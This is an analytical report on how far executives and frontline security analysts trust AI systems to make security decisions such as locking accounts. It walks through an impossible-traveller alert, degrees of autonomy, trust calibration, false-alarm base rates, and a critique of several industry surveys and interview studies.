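# Executive and frontline trust in delegating security decisions to AI systems

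## Security decisions, delegation and trust

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks, investigates alerts and responds when an attack is real. Over the past decade, SOCs have handed part of this work to machine-learning software, and more recently to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of these systems sort alerts or give advice. Some also lock accounts, isolate machines or block traffic, and a few do so without human approval.

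Delegation means giving an AI system the authority to make a security decision, with or without human approval. The people who have to agree on it have very different jobs. Frontline staff are the analysts and engineers who handle alerts and use the system daily. Operational managers run the security operations center (SOC) day to day. Executives, such as the chief executive and the chief information security officer (CISO), set budgets and answer for the results.

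### One alert, from sign-in to containment

Suppose an employee's account signs in from Hamburg at 9:02 and from Singapore at 9:40. Staff in a security operations centre (SOC) call this an "impossible traveller" alert, because nobody can travel that far in 38 minutes. Someone may have stolen the password, or nothing may be wrong and the employee has just switched on a VPN, a service that routes traffic through a server elsewhere.

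Both sign-ins go into a security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which collects logs from across the organisation and compares them with detection rules. One rule matches and raises the alert without a person deciding anything at that moment. A security engineer had already decided what would trigger the alert by writing the rule and setting its sensitivity.

The alert then joins a queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which Tier 1 analysts do the first sorting, or triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden intruders and do forensic work. The Tier 1 analyst decides whether our alert is worth investigating, then closes it or passes it on. The Tier 2 analyst looks for information missing from the alert,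 such as whether the employee is travelling, whether this laptop has signed in before, and whether the Singapore session opened the mailbox and started forwarding messages.

If the answers point to a thief, someone must order containment, which here means locking the account and ending its open sessions to stop the suspected attack from spreading. The SOC's written procedure for each kind of incident, called a playbook, normally specifies who may do this. An analyst can often lock an ordinary account on their own authority, but containing a payroll server usually requires the operational manager's approval and sometimes the CISO's.

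A CISO will probably never see a given security alert. CISOs typically receive alert counts and response times, with a written report when an incident turns serious. The chief executive sees less, perhaps a summary after a breach or a complaint that the finance team could not log in on payday. Both are still accountable for the outcome. In its revised guidance on incident response, the US standards body NIST (2025) asks organisations to integrate this work across their operations as part of managing cybersecurity risk, which makes it more than a job for specialists.

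### What AI does at each step

Machine-learning detectors have been in SOCs longest. Engineers train them on past activity to score each new event. For the Singapore sign-in, a detector might weigh the distance, the device and the employee's habits, then produce a score without explaining it. Related models filter out probable false alarms, rank the remaining alerts and group connected ones into a single incident. Research on these systems is extensive, but it provides little of the evidence that matters most to a buyer. Only a small share of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed tested a system in a working SOC.

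During triage and investigation, a language-model assistant can summarise an employee's recent sign-ins, write search queries, suggest a next step and draft the report. *Hephaestus* (2026), a paper on AI for security research, cites Microsoft's Guided Response, a production system that summarises incidents, recommends actions and retrieves similar past cases.

The best evidence on how SOC staff use these assistants is *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for reports and summaries, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. One CISO, however, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language-model application to triage our alert, the impossible traveller. A SOC manager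 elsewhere said a model kept flagging nightly backups as suspicious because it lacked the information that large encrypted transfers at night were routine there. The participants were volunteers with experience of language models, mostly in Western Europe, and the findings record their perceptions rather than measured performance.

Agents go further because they choose and carry out their own steps. Security teams have long used scripts that lock an account when a fixed condition is met. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) distinguishes this predefined automation from agents that adjust their approach as they work. An agent investigating the Singapore sign-in might check the device, search the mailbox for new forwarding rules, decide to check the travel calendar too, and then end the session.

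However, a system can act without being an agent of this kind. Microsoft sells a feature called automatic attack disruption that disables accounts and isolates devices without prior approval. Microsoft says it uses a mixture of graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models. An organisation can give a great deal of authority to fairly simple software, so a system's authority is not a measure of its sophistication.

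### Four degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is how far a system may act without a person's approval, and researchers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank made for remotely controlled undersea work. The car industry has its own levels for self-driving. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities.

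For security work four degrees are enough, and the sign-in alert shows how they differ.

When the system can only *advise*, it reports that the Singapore session looks like theft and recommends locking the account. The analyst must make the decision and lock the account, so it stays unlocked while the analyst is away.

When the system acts after approval, it prepares the lock and waits for an analyst to press a button. This resembles the approver role in Feng and colleagues' scheme, and it is only as reliable as the analyst's review. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that because the tool works, people skip the review once, then again, until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

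*Act with a chance to undo.* The system locks the account at once and tells the analyst, who can release it. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption works this way, since security staff can reverse all of its automatic actions. Releasing the account restores the employee's access, but it does not bring back a payment run missed during the lockout. Staff cannot reverse some other security actions at all. Microsoft warns in its guidance on false positives that these include commands sent through Live Response, its tool for working on a machine remotely.

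When the system *acts alone*, it locks the account and closes the case, and people see only totals, not individual decisions. Letting people undo its actions makes little difference if nobody reviews them.

Experienced people disagree about where even this simple alert belongs. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that delay is the greater risk, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automated action too dangerous and doubted that it was feasible. Both were talking about incident response in general, and they may have disagreed partly because they had different accounts in mind.

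### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Saying that the second analyst "doesn't trust the system" mixes up several things. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the standard way to separate them. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. A SOC analyst who trusts the system is willing to depend on it when a mistake would do serious harm.

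Trustworthiness is how capable the system really is, and reliance is what people do with its output. Lee and See place both along a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An analyst with two hundred alerts waiting may accept recommendations she doubts, while another may think highly of the system but ignore it because it takes too long to open. Asking either analyst about trust in a survey will therefore not show how they use the system.

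Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See add two refinements that matter in a SOC. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a system can get much worse while trust in it hardly changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. An analyst with specific trust might follow the system on impossible-travel alerts, ignore it on malware, and become wary of it on both in the week after the company changes its VPN.

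In this account, people base their trust on three kinds of information: performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. People's general readiness to trust is also a poor guide to how well they will catch a system's failures. In one experiment that the review cites, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

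Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the resulting mistakes misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. For AI advice, the corresponding terms are over-reliance, following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance, rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give an example of each: the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours, and operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with the automation. They count abuse as a cause of both misuse and disuse, so an analyst's misuse or disuse of a system may result from a decision made well above the SOC.

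### False alarms and the base rate

False alarms are a common cause of disuse. In the SOC, a false positive is harmless activity that the system treats as an attack, and a false negative is an attack that it treats as harmless. The number of each depends heavily on the base rate, the share of alerts that come from real attacks. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

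This illustration, with invented counts, assumes 100,000 alerts at that rate and a system that catches nine in ten attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts.

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the alert | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| System passes the alert | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Recall, the share of real attacks that the system catches, is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Precision, the share of its flags that are real attacks, is 9 out of 1,009, or 0.9%, so an analyst who opens the flags will find more than a hundred false alarms for every attack. The system classifies 99% of alerts correctly, but software that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly.

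Precision changes with the system's place in the queue. If earlier filtering raises the base rate to one in a hundred, the same recall and 1% error rate give a precision of about 48%. Automatic attack disruption uses this effect by combining many signals into one incident before it acts. Microsoft reports a precision of 99% or higher for its containment actions, based on its own production data, which no outsider appears to have checked. If the figure is accurate, up to one containment in a hundred affects someone innocent. Precision does not measure how many attacks go uncontained, and a cautious system can achieve high precision by acting rarely.

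Whether false positives or false negatives are worse also depends on how much autonomy the system has. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted language models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. That makes sense if the system only advises, but if it also acts, a false positive can lock an account or isolate a machine.

### Why the question is pressing

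Attackers often move faster than analysts can work through a queue of alerts. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system accessed to a second. Among the criminal intrusions it tracked in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells products that promise a quick response, so it benefits from alarming numbers, and a breakout is not yet a catastrophe. Even so, a Tier 1 analyst would not have opened the alert within 27 seconds, and any system that had to wait for a person before acting would have been too late to prevent that breakout.

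A wrong automatic action can spread quickly. In April 2025 Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, began marking healthy accounts as having leaked passwords, and administrators at various organisations reported mass lockouts, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. Microsoft explained that it had logged some users' sign-in tokens by mistake and set off false alerts when it cancelled the tokens to protect customers. Automatic blocking then acted on those alerts. Microsoft's explanation involved no misjudgement by an AI model. One administrator, writing in Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), was locked out on a Saturday morning, saw nothing about the fault on Microsoft's service dashboard, and got back in by resetting his password. He thought it lucky that the fault occurred over a holiday,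 when administrators had time to repair accounts.

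## What executives and frontline staff say about AI autonomy

Several surveys have compared what executives and frontline staff say about AI in the SOC. Companies that sell security products or cyber insurance paid for all of them. Their questions differ widely, and only one compared how willing the two groups were to let AI act alone.

### Who would let AI act alone

Exabeam, which sells SIEM software and other SOC tools, hired the polling firm Sapio Research to survey 1,000 cybersecurity professionals in 17 countries in February and March 2025. According to ITPro's *Executives think AI can supercharge cybersecurity teams*, 38% of executives were willing to let AI complete tasks independently, compared with 10% of analysts. The gap was wider on productivity. Exabeam (2025) reports that 71% of executives and 22% of analysts thought AI had significantly improved their teams' productivity.

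It is unclear exactly what people were agreeing to. Exabeam's announcement refers to trusting AI "to act on its own", and its summary page, *From Hype to Help* (2025), shortens this to trusting "AI on its own". Help Net Security's *One in three security teams trust AI to act autonomously* describes the executives as "willing to let AI act independently in cyber defense". An analyst could easily say yes to one of these and no to another. She might be willing to let the system close duplicate alerts by itself but not trust it to lock accounts.

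Exabeam also left "AI" undefined so that the answers would cover everything from machine learning to agents. An executive thinking of a spam filter and an analyst thinking of an agent that isolates servers could therefore give opposite answers even if they agreed about both systems. Exabeam quotes one analyst whose comment is more specific than any of the percentages: "we just don't trust it to work reliably without us watching it."

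The announcement does not give the number of executives among the 1,000 respondents, but it can be estimated from the totals. Across the whole sample, 29% trusted AI to act alone, compared with 38% of executives and 10% of analysts. If everyone was either an executive or an analyst, about 68% were executives. The same calculation for the productivity question, where the overall figure was 56%, gives about 69%. The sample probably included other roles, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that "one in three security teams" mostly reflects what executives think. In a SOC with ten analysts for every executive, the same answers would average about 13%.

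Geography may account for some of the gap between roles. ITPro puts the share ready for autonomous AI at 43% in India, the Middle East, Turkey and Africa combined, 32% in Britain, Ireland and continental Europe, and 23% in North America. The widest gap between regions is therefore 20 points, compared with 28 between roles. If the sample had more executives in India and more analysts in the United States, some of the difference between roles would come from location. The announcement does not break the regional figures down by role.

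The survey's sponsor, Exabeam, also had a commercial interest in the results. *There's Hope Beyond the Hype* (2025), which Exabeam published the day it announced them, argues that security teams need AI that acts without waiting for a prompt, and offers the company's own product, Exabeam Nova, as an example. That argument fits poorly with a survey in which nine out of ten analysts would not let AI act alone. Exabeam's interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but a wide gap between executives and frontline staff helps its sales pitch, because it blames the gap on today's tools and sells new ones.

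The survey answers are also becoming outdated. In a yearly survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, the share of practitioners whose organisations actively used AI for security rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. Many of the analysts who answered no in Exabeam's early 2025 survey may have had little experience with AI.

### How much authority the AI already has

The research firm AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries online in October and November 2025 for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a report by Darktrace, which sells AI security software. One item, headed "Level of AI autonomy in your SOC today", asked about current practice. Darktrace's *How AI is reshaping cybersecurity operations* (2026) gives the answers by role.

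| Level of AI autonomy | CISOs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: acts independently, including some remediation | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| Medium: acts with human approval | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| Low: only recommends | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| None: no role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Not sure | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

The answers in this table describe how much autonomy the AI has, not how much respondents trust it. A CISO could answer "high" and wish the level were lower, while an analyst who answered "low" could want more. People may still be overseeing a system rated "high", since that rating covers both systems whose actions can be undone and systems that act alone.

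Darktrace highlights the top row, where CISOs are twice as likely as threat analysts to report high autonomy. The difference is bigger two rows down, where more than a quarter of threat analysts but hardly any CISOs say the AI only makes recommendations. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the AI can act at all, even with approval.

Darktrace thinks leaders believe they have deployed the most advanced technology, while practitioners are more realistic. Some evidence supports this. Executives and managers reported above-average use of every type of AI, which the company thinks may be because vendors' hype works better on them. In Darktrace's survey a year earlier, 60% of CISOs said they knew exactly which types of AI their organisation used, compared with 10% of analysts and operators, Sims reported in *Security Matters* magazine. But this gap could equally mean that CISOs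 are better informed.

CISOs and analysts may also have answered differently simply because they had different systems in mind. A CISO is responsible for the whole organisation, including the email filter that quarantines messages and the software that isolates infected laptops, while an analyst may be responsible only for her own console. Darktrace does not say that it matched CISOs with analysts from the same SOC, so the two groups may have been describing different companies. Within a single SOC, someone could resolve the disagreement in an afternoon by checking the system's settings.

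The SANS AI Survey found a difference in the opposite direction. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers from 536 practitioners and, from a separate questionnaire, 57 CISOs and other senior security leaders. Both groups were asked how mature their organisation's AI deployment was, if it used AI. Among practitioners, 11% called it mission-critical, meaning that its failure would have a massive impact on security, but only one leader did. Another 7% of practitioners chose "fully autonomous". Apparently no leader did, since the leaders' other answers add up to about 100%. The survey had 14 sponsors, including Google and Microsoft (SANS Institute, 2026).

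Bromiley may be right that teams are running AI deeper in production than their leaders realise, but the evidence is thin. Only about 43 of the leaders worked at organisations that used AI. If 11% of all such leaders considered their AI mission-critical, a sample of that size would include about five of them on average, and one or none about 4% of the time. The answer options were "experimental", "early production", "mature production", "mission-critical" and "fully autonomous", which mix how established a system is with how much depends on it and how freely it acts. Someone running a small trial of a fully autonomous agent could correctly answer "experimental" or "fully autonomous", but could choose only one. A system can also be mission-critical without having any authority. If analysts see only the alerts that a filter lets through, the filter's failure would be a disaster even though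 it never locks an account.

### Where executives are the more worried group

Executives are sometimes more wary of AI than operational managers. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) reports that executives were 1.6 times as likely as operational managers to be highly concerned about how AI vendors handle their organisation's security data. The research firm Omdia surveyed 500 security professionals for Rapid7 in February and March 2026. Rapid7 sells managed detection and response, a service in which an outside team watches a customer's systems.

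That is a worry about suppliers. A CISO can be alarmed that a vendor stores the company's logs abroad and still be happy to let that vendor's software lock accounts at night. The ratio also gives little indication of how common the worry is, since 1.6 could mean 16% against 10% or 64% against 40%.

Rapid7 compared executives with operational managers, but it describes the finding more loosely on the page where it offers the full report. There it says executives are 1.6 times as likely as "practitioners" to be highly concerned about "AI governance", and more worried than "their own teams". Operational managers made up 40% of the sample, CISOs and chief security officers 41%, security engineers 13%, and threat hunters and incident responders only 3%, or about 15 people. Rapid7 also says that frontline SOC teams have strong confidence in AI, but we can't learn much about that from this sample.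 It found that 41% of respondents worried about over-reliance but didn't split the figure by role, which would have made it more useful here.

Executives also differ among themselves. AXIS, which sells cyber insurance, commissioned an independent company to survey 261 chief executives and 239 CISOs between 22 and 29 October 2025, at companies with at least 250 employees in the United States and Britain. The survey asked how far, if at all, they "personally trust AI tools to help make cybersecurity decisions". AXIS's *AI Impact on Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the chief executives trusted them, compared with 58.6% of the CISOs.

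An AI that helps make decisions may only give advice, which is the lowest of the four degrees of autonomy. A chief executive who said yes to that help has therefore not agreed to let the AI lock anything itself.

Chief executives trusted the tools more than CISOs did only in Britain, where the figures were 49.6% and 37.0%. In the United States, they were 82.6% and 83.0%. Across both jobs, trust was about 40 points higher in the United States than in Britain, a much larger difference than the one between chief executives and CISOs. The combined figures exaggerate the gap between the jobs because the sample had more American chief executives than American CISOs. With equal numbers from each country, the gap would shrink from 8.5 points to about 6. A British company with an American parent might learn more from comparing the British and American offices than from comparing its chief executive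 with its CISO.

Articles about a survey can also misrepresent its figures. The World Economic Forum's *Preparedness paradox*, an article on the AXIS results, says that CISOs are less confident than chief executives that AI will strengthen their defences, and gives the figures as "19.5% vs. 29.7%". In AXIS's own report, these are the shares who were *not* confident: 19.5% of chief executives and 29.7% of CISOs. Readers of the article could conclude that most chief executives lacked confidence in AI, when about 73% of them were confident.

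### What the samples can bear

The smaller a group, the more its percentage depends on who happened to be surveyed. For a share *p* of a group of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For "half of leaders" in the SANS AI Survey, which is 50% of 57 people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/57), or 13 percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 63%.

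This matters for Bromiley's first finding, that half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Both groups answered an identically worded question, and he calls the 14-point gap "a real perception difference". The identical wording rules out a difference in the question as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out chance. The margin of error is 13 points for the leaders and 4 for the practitioners, which gives a margin of nearly 14 points for the gap (the square root of the sum of their squares). The true gap could therefore be close to zero or close to 28 points. Leaders and practitioners may also have worked for different organisations, in which case both could be right about their own.

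Bromiley adds that some leaders claim to have a formal programme while also saying they are still in the early stages of writing policy. The first answer was given by 50% and the second by 44%. These add up to less than 100%, so it is possible that no leader gave both.

One gap easily passes this test, but it concerns staffing rather than AI. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) compares 444 practitioners with 69 senior leaders and finds that 59% of leaders, but only 32% of practitioners, think management pays close attention to the SOC's hiring and retention needs. Crowley writes that this 27-point gap has persisted in every year the question was asked, but he also says that the leaders' questionnaire was new in 2026. The ten years of surveys can therefore show only that practitioners have long been unhappy about this.

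The staffing gap is almost as wide as Exabeam's 28-point gap over letting AI act alone, so leaders and staff can disagree this much about how their workplace runs even when AI isn't involved. Some of Exabeam's gap may come from the same general disagreement. To find out how much, a pollster would have to ask both groups about a tool that doesn't use AI as well.

The table applies the same calculation to each of the main comparisons.

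| Survey and question | Senior group | Other group | People in each group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exabeam: would let AI act alone | 38% | 10% | about 680 and 320, if there were no other roles | 28 ± 5 |
| Darktrace: the AI has high autonomy | 18% | 9% | about 450 and 120 | 9 ± 6 |
| Darktrace: the AI only recommends | 5% | 27% | about 450 and 120 | 22 ± 8, with analysts higher |
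| AXIS: trust AI to help decide (chief executives and CISOs) | 67.1% | 58.6% | 261 and 239 | 8.5 ± 8.5 |
| Bromiley: has a formal AI risk programme | 50% | 36% | 57 and 536 | 14 ± 14 |
| Crowley: management attends to staffing | 59% | 32% | 69 and 444 | 27 ± 12 |

The group sizes for Darktrace are approximate. Its methodology page lists CISOs and other security executives as 29% of the sample and operators, analysts and incident responders as 8%, but the shares for all roles add up to 112%, perhaps because some people chose more than one role. If the 8% are the "threat analysts" in the autonomy question, the 9% of them who report high autonomy are about eleven people.

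Exabeam's 28-point gap is too large to be explained by chance, even if the estimated group sizes are badly wrong. If the sample included only 50 analysts, the margin of error on their 10% would be about 8 points. The survey's vague question and the possible effect of region are bigger problems.

All these margins are also too small. The formula is valid only for a random sample of the whole profession, and surveys of people who choose to respond rarely come close to that.

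Finally, "practitioner" often includes managers as well as frontline staff. In the SANS SOC Survey, at least 110 of the 444 practitioners were managers or directors, and 86 were SOC analysts. In the SANS AI Survey, 14% were security managers or directors and 10% were SOC analysts. Operational managers may well think more like CISOs than like frontline staff, and if so, counting them as practitioners makes the gap look smaller than it is.

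### Asking the question inside one organisation

These surveys don't show what a particular CISO's own analysts think. She can find out in a week by asking them, and the results will be more reliable because all her analysts work with the same system. Crowley advises SOC leaders to measure the gap with management directly instead of arguing from impressions. He is writing about staffing, but the advice applies just as well to AI.

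The most important step is to ask every role the same question about one named action, with the consequences stated. People asked "Do you trust AI to act on its own?" will each imagine a different AI and a different action. For the impossible-traveller alert, the question, with invented figures that the organisation would replace with its own, might read as follows.

> An employee's account signs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the sign-ins. The second sign-in comes from a device we have never seen, and the AI system rates it as probable theft. It is 2 a.m. and one analyst is on call. If the system locks the account by mistake, the employee cannot work until the analyst releases it, which usually takes 40 minutes. If the theft is real and nobody locks the account, the thief can read and forward the employee's mail until the analyst opens the alert, which usually takes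 90 minutes. Should we let the system (a) do nothing and leave the alert to the analyst; (b) recommend a lock; (c) prepare the lock and wait for the analyst to approve it; (d) lock the account at once and alert the analyst, who can release it; or (e) lock the account and close the case? You can also answer (f) "I don't know."

The answers match the four degrees of autonomy, so each translates directly into a setting. The question describes the harm that could come from acting wrongly and from waiting, because mentioning only the locked-out employee or only the thief would bias people towards or away from caution. The delays in the question should come from the SOC's records. If nobody knows how long it takes to release a locked account at night, the organisation should find out before asking anyone to accept the risk.

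It helps to first ask, "Out of the last 100 alerts like this that the system rated as probable theft, how many do you think were harmless?" If executives guess 2 and analysts guess 30, they disagree about a fact, and the case records can settle it. If both guess about 10 but still choose different settings, better statistics won't help much, because they disagree about how much harm is acceptable or who will have to deal with it. People should guess before they see the real error rate, because seeing it would hide differences in their estimates.

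The organisation should ask separately what the system does today when this alert comes in. It can check the answers against the system's settings, which Darktrace could not do with its respondents. If half the executives wrongly think the AI already locks accounts, they may be about to approve a much bigger change than they realise.

It is also worth asking analysts whether they would let an ordinary script lock the account whenever a fixed rule matches. If they reject the script as firmly as the AI, they object to automatic lockouts, and a better model won't win them over. If they accept the script but reject the AI, they object to the AI itself, perhaps because they can predict what the script will do.

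The question can then be repeated with only the consequences changed, for example by replacing the ordinary employee with the finance director on the last day of the quarter, or the account with the payroll server. Confidence also varies by task. In the SANS AI Survey, 49% of practitioners said they had confidence in AI decisions made without a person for threat classification, 37% for incident response and 30% for confirming that a threat is real. An organisation that asks only about "AI in the SOC" will get some average of answers like these, which it cannot use to configure anything.

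In a small organisation, the results should be counts. If two of three executives and four of twelve analysts would let the system lock the account at once, reporting "67% against 33%" would exaggerate how many people answered. There is no sampling error when everyone answers, but if only seven of the twelve analysts reply, the other five could reverse the result.

People also need to feel safe answering honestly. In Exabeam's survey, 53% of executives expected AI to increase job security, compared with 19% of analysts. An analyst may adjust her answer if she suspects it will help decide whether the company still needs her. Someone outside the SOC's chain of command should collect the replies before any meeting where the CISO gives her own view, and can then report the analysts' answers without names. A group of three executives is too small for anonymity, and it is better to tell them so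 beforehand.

Before sending out the survey, the organiser should try it on one or two people from each role and ask them to explain the question in their own words. If an executive thinks "lock the account" means deleting it, or an analyst assumes that the on-call colleague is asleep, the organiser should reword the question. The final wording should stay the same whenever the organisation repeats the survey, because answers to differently worded questions are hard to compare.

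## Why executives and frontline staff differ

The trust gap between executives and analysts has at least six plausible causes, which call for different remedies. If analysts are sceptical because they see mistakes that never reach the CISO, she could narrow the gap by going through those mistakes with them, but this wouldn't help if analysts are sceptical because they expect the system to replace them. We can test each explanation, at least roughly, against what people say about their work.

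| Possible cause | What we should find if it matters |
|---|---|
| Executives see totals, while analysts see individual failures | People in the same SOC disagree about the same tool |
| Analysts handle the false positives, while executives answer for breaches and budgets | Analysts complain more about false positives, and executives about slow responses |
| Each role fears a different kind of blame | Trust depends on who approved the system, even when its accuracy stays the same |
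| Analysts' jobs are at stake | Analysts who feel secure are as willing to delegate as executives |
| Executives hear more from vendors | People who know the products well are sceptical whatever their rank |
| Executives carry duties over data, law and suppliers | Executives are the more cautious group on those subjects |

Several of these could be true at once.

Three interview studies are better evidence about causes than the surveys, because the researchers could ask people to explain their answers. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from six industries. They recruited six of the 18 by asking participants to suggest their own manager or analyst, so some of the disagreements they found are between people in the same SOC. For *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed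 18 people who use, manage, build or study security tools, recruited between November 2021 and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Seven were in management and only two were analysts. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including seven analysts, nine engineers, two SOC managers, four CISOs and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation to test its defences.

These samples are too small to show how common a view is, and Thurner and colleagues say they did not design their study to compare roles. The managers in Kokulu and colleagues' study worked in SOCs, so most were probably operational managers rather than executives.

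### Totals and individual failures

One SOC manager told Kokulu and colleagues that the team had 30 minutes to mitigate the most urgent attacks, an hour for the next level down, and up to 48 hours for the least urgent. The team met these targets 87% of the time. The manager was unhappy with that rate and answered "Automation" when the interviewer asked how to improve it.

That makes sense judging by the 87% alone, but the figure doesn't show whether the team reached the right conclusion in the cases it finished on time. Software that closed every alert immediately would raise it to 100% while letting attackers through. An analyst in the same study similarly complained that counting events ignores how many were false positives and makes a SOC look as though it is improving. Half of the analysts thought their SOC's metrics were inefficient, compared with 10% of the managers. One manager, however,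 said that numbers that don't show the impact of an incident are generally not very effective.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from analysts and managers who worked together. One analyst found the SOC's automatic reports ambiguous and short of context, while that analyst's manager thought the reporting was in perfect condition. Another analyst said the reports often left out information needed for a particular incident, which wasted a lot of research time, but that analyst's manager also thought they were fine. In both cases the analyst and manager were judging the same reports, so they didn't disagree because they had different systems in mind, as CISOs and analysts may have in the Darktrace survey. The sample may be biased, though, because managers who referred analysts to the researchers could choose which ones.

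However, managers see more than averages, including some failures that analysts don't see. Two-thirds of the managers told Kokulu and colleagues that malfunctioning tools were a problem, compared with 38% of the analysts. The researchers point out that an analyst may be responsible for a few tools, while the manager is responsible for all of them. When one SOC's SIEM broke down and the vendor took a week to fix it, the manager had to deal with it. Analysts may be the only ones to notice when a tool is working but gives a poor answer, such as a report that lacks context.

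A confidence score, which shows how sure a model is of its classification, can also be useful to a manager and nearly useless to an analyst. In a study by Mink and colleagues, a participant in management liked these scores because a company could base policy on them, such as investigating anything below 70% by hand, and because they are easy to explain to the business people who own the risk. A researcher said that a score of 72% makes security people nervous because they want to be either right or wrong. Both reactions are reasonable. If the scores are accurate, about 28 of every 100 alerts that score 72% will be wrong, and a manager can hire enough staff to check them, but an analyst looking at a single alert can't tell whether it is one of the 28.

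Frontline staff also differ from each other because they see different things at work. The red teamers in Thurner and colleagues' study worried especially about language-model tools with powerful permissions. One of them had found a misconfigured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that gave access to every employee's salary. An analyst who only used such a tool to summarise reports would have had no reason to think of that risk.

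### False alarms, delays and missed attacks

Kokulu and colleagues' study does not support the idea that false positives make analysts sceptical. If they did, analysts should complain about them more than managers do, but only one of the eight analysts and two of the ten managers considered the false positive rate a problem. Their teams dealt with false alarms by tuning, which means adjusting the detection rules after each mistake. A manager explained that tuning has a drawback, because eliminating every false positive means missing some real attacks.

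Mink and colleagues heard the opposite about machine learning tools. Their participants described false positives as the main drawback, and a member of management with 25 years' experience said customers would "immediately throw it out" if false alarms became too frustrating. Participants were more forgiving of false negatives because a second tool might catch what the first one missed.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kokulu and colleagues asked about whatever systems the SOC had, many of which staff could correct themselves. An engineer told Mink and colleagues that you can fix an error in a rule by adding another clause, but to fix one in a machine-learning model you need to collect many examples of that case and retrain it. False positives may therefore damage trust more when the people who deal with them can't fix the cause. In both studies, though, analysts were not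 the only people who made the complaint.

By the time Thurner and colleagues interviewed CISOs and analysts, people were more worried about attacks that a language model might wrongly dismiss. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one CISO said. In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance as the biggest of the five risks they were asked about, because an analyst who trusts a wrong answer may let an intruder through. CISOs and analysts agreed about this, so it can't explain why they differ.

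Managers and analysts differ more on response speed. Half of the managers who answered Kokulu and colleagues' question thought their SOC responded too slowly, compared with a fifth of the analysts. The gap was wider on automation, which 78% of managers and 33% of analysts thought their SOC had too little of. The CISOs in Thurner and colleagues' study similarly said that automation is essential because systems raise billions of alerts a day.

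The automation figures are less solid than they look. The 78% is seven of nine managers, and the 33% is at most two of six analysts, since the study included only eight. If managers and analysts held identical views, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, about one time in eight. The researchers also wrote automation questions specifically for the analysts, partly to learn whether their SOCs let them automate their own systems, so the two groups may not have answered quite the same question.

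The managers wanted automation because they had deadlines to meet and too few people to meet them. Analysts also welcomed it when it saved them tedious work. One used to spend an hour every morning collecting figures from 20 clients by hand, and was pleased that software now did it in a couple of minutes. Another complained that the SOC didn't use automation enough.

The evidence supports only half of this explanation. Managers seem to feel the harm from delays more strongly than analysts do, but nothing here shows that analysts feel the harm from false alarms more strongly than managers. How these harms should affect the decision to delegate is a separate question from who notices them.

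### Blame and governance

A CISO asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor would be responsible if a language model made a mistake. If attackers encrypted a customer's files because the model had missed something, the CISO said, the customer would want "accountability" and would not be interested in the technology.

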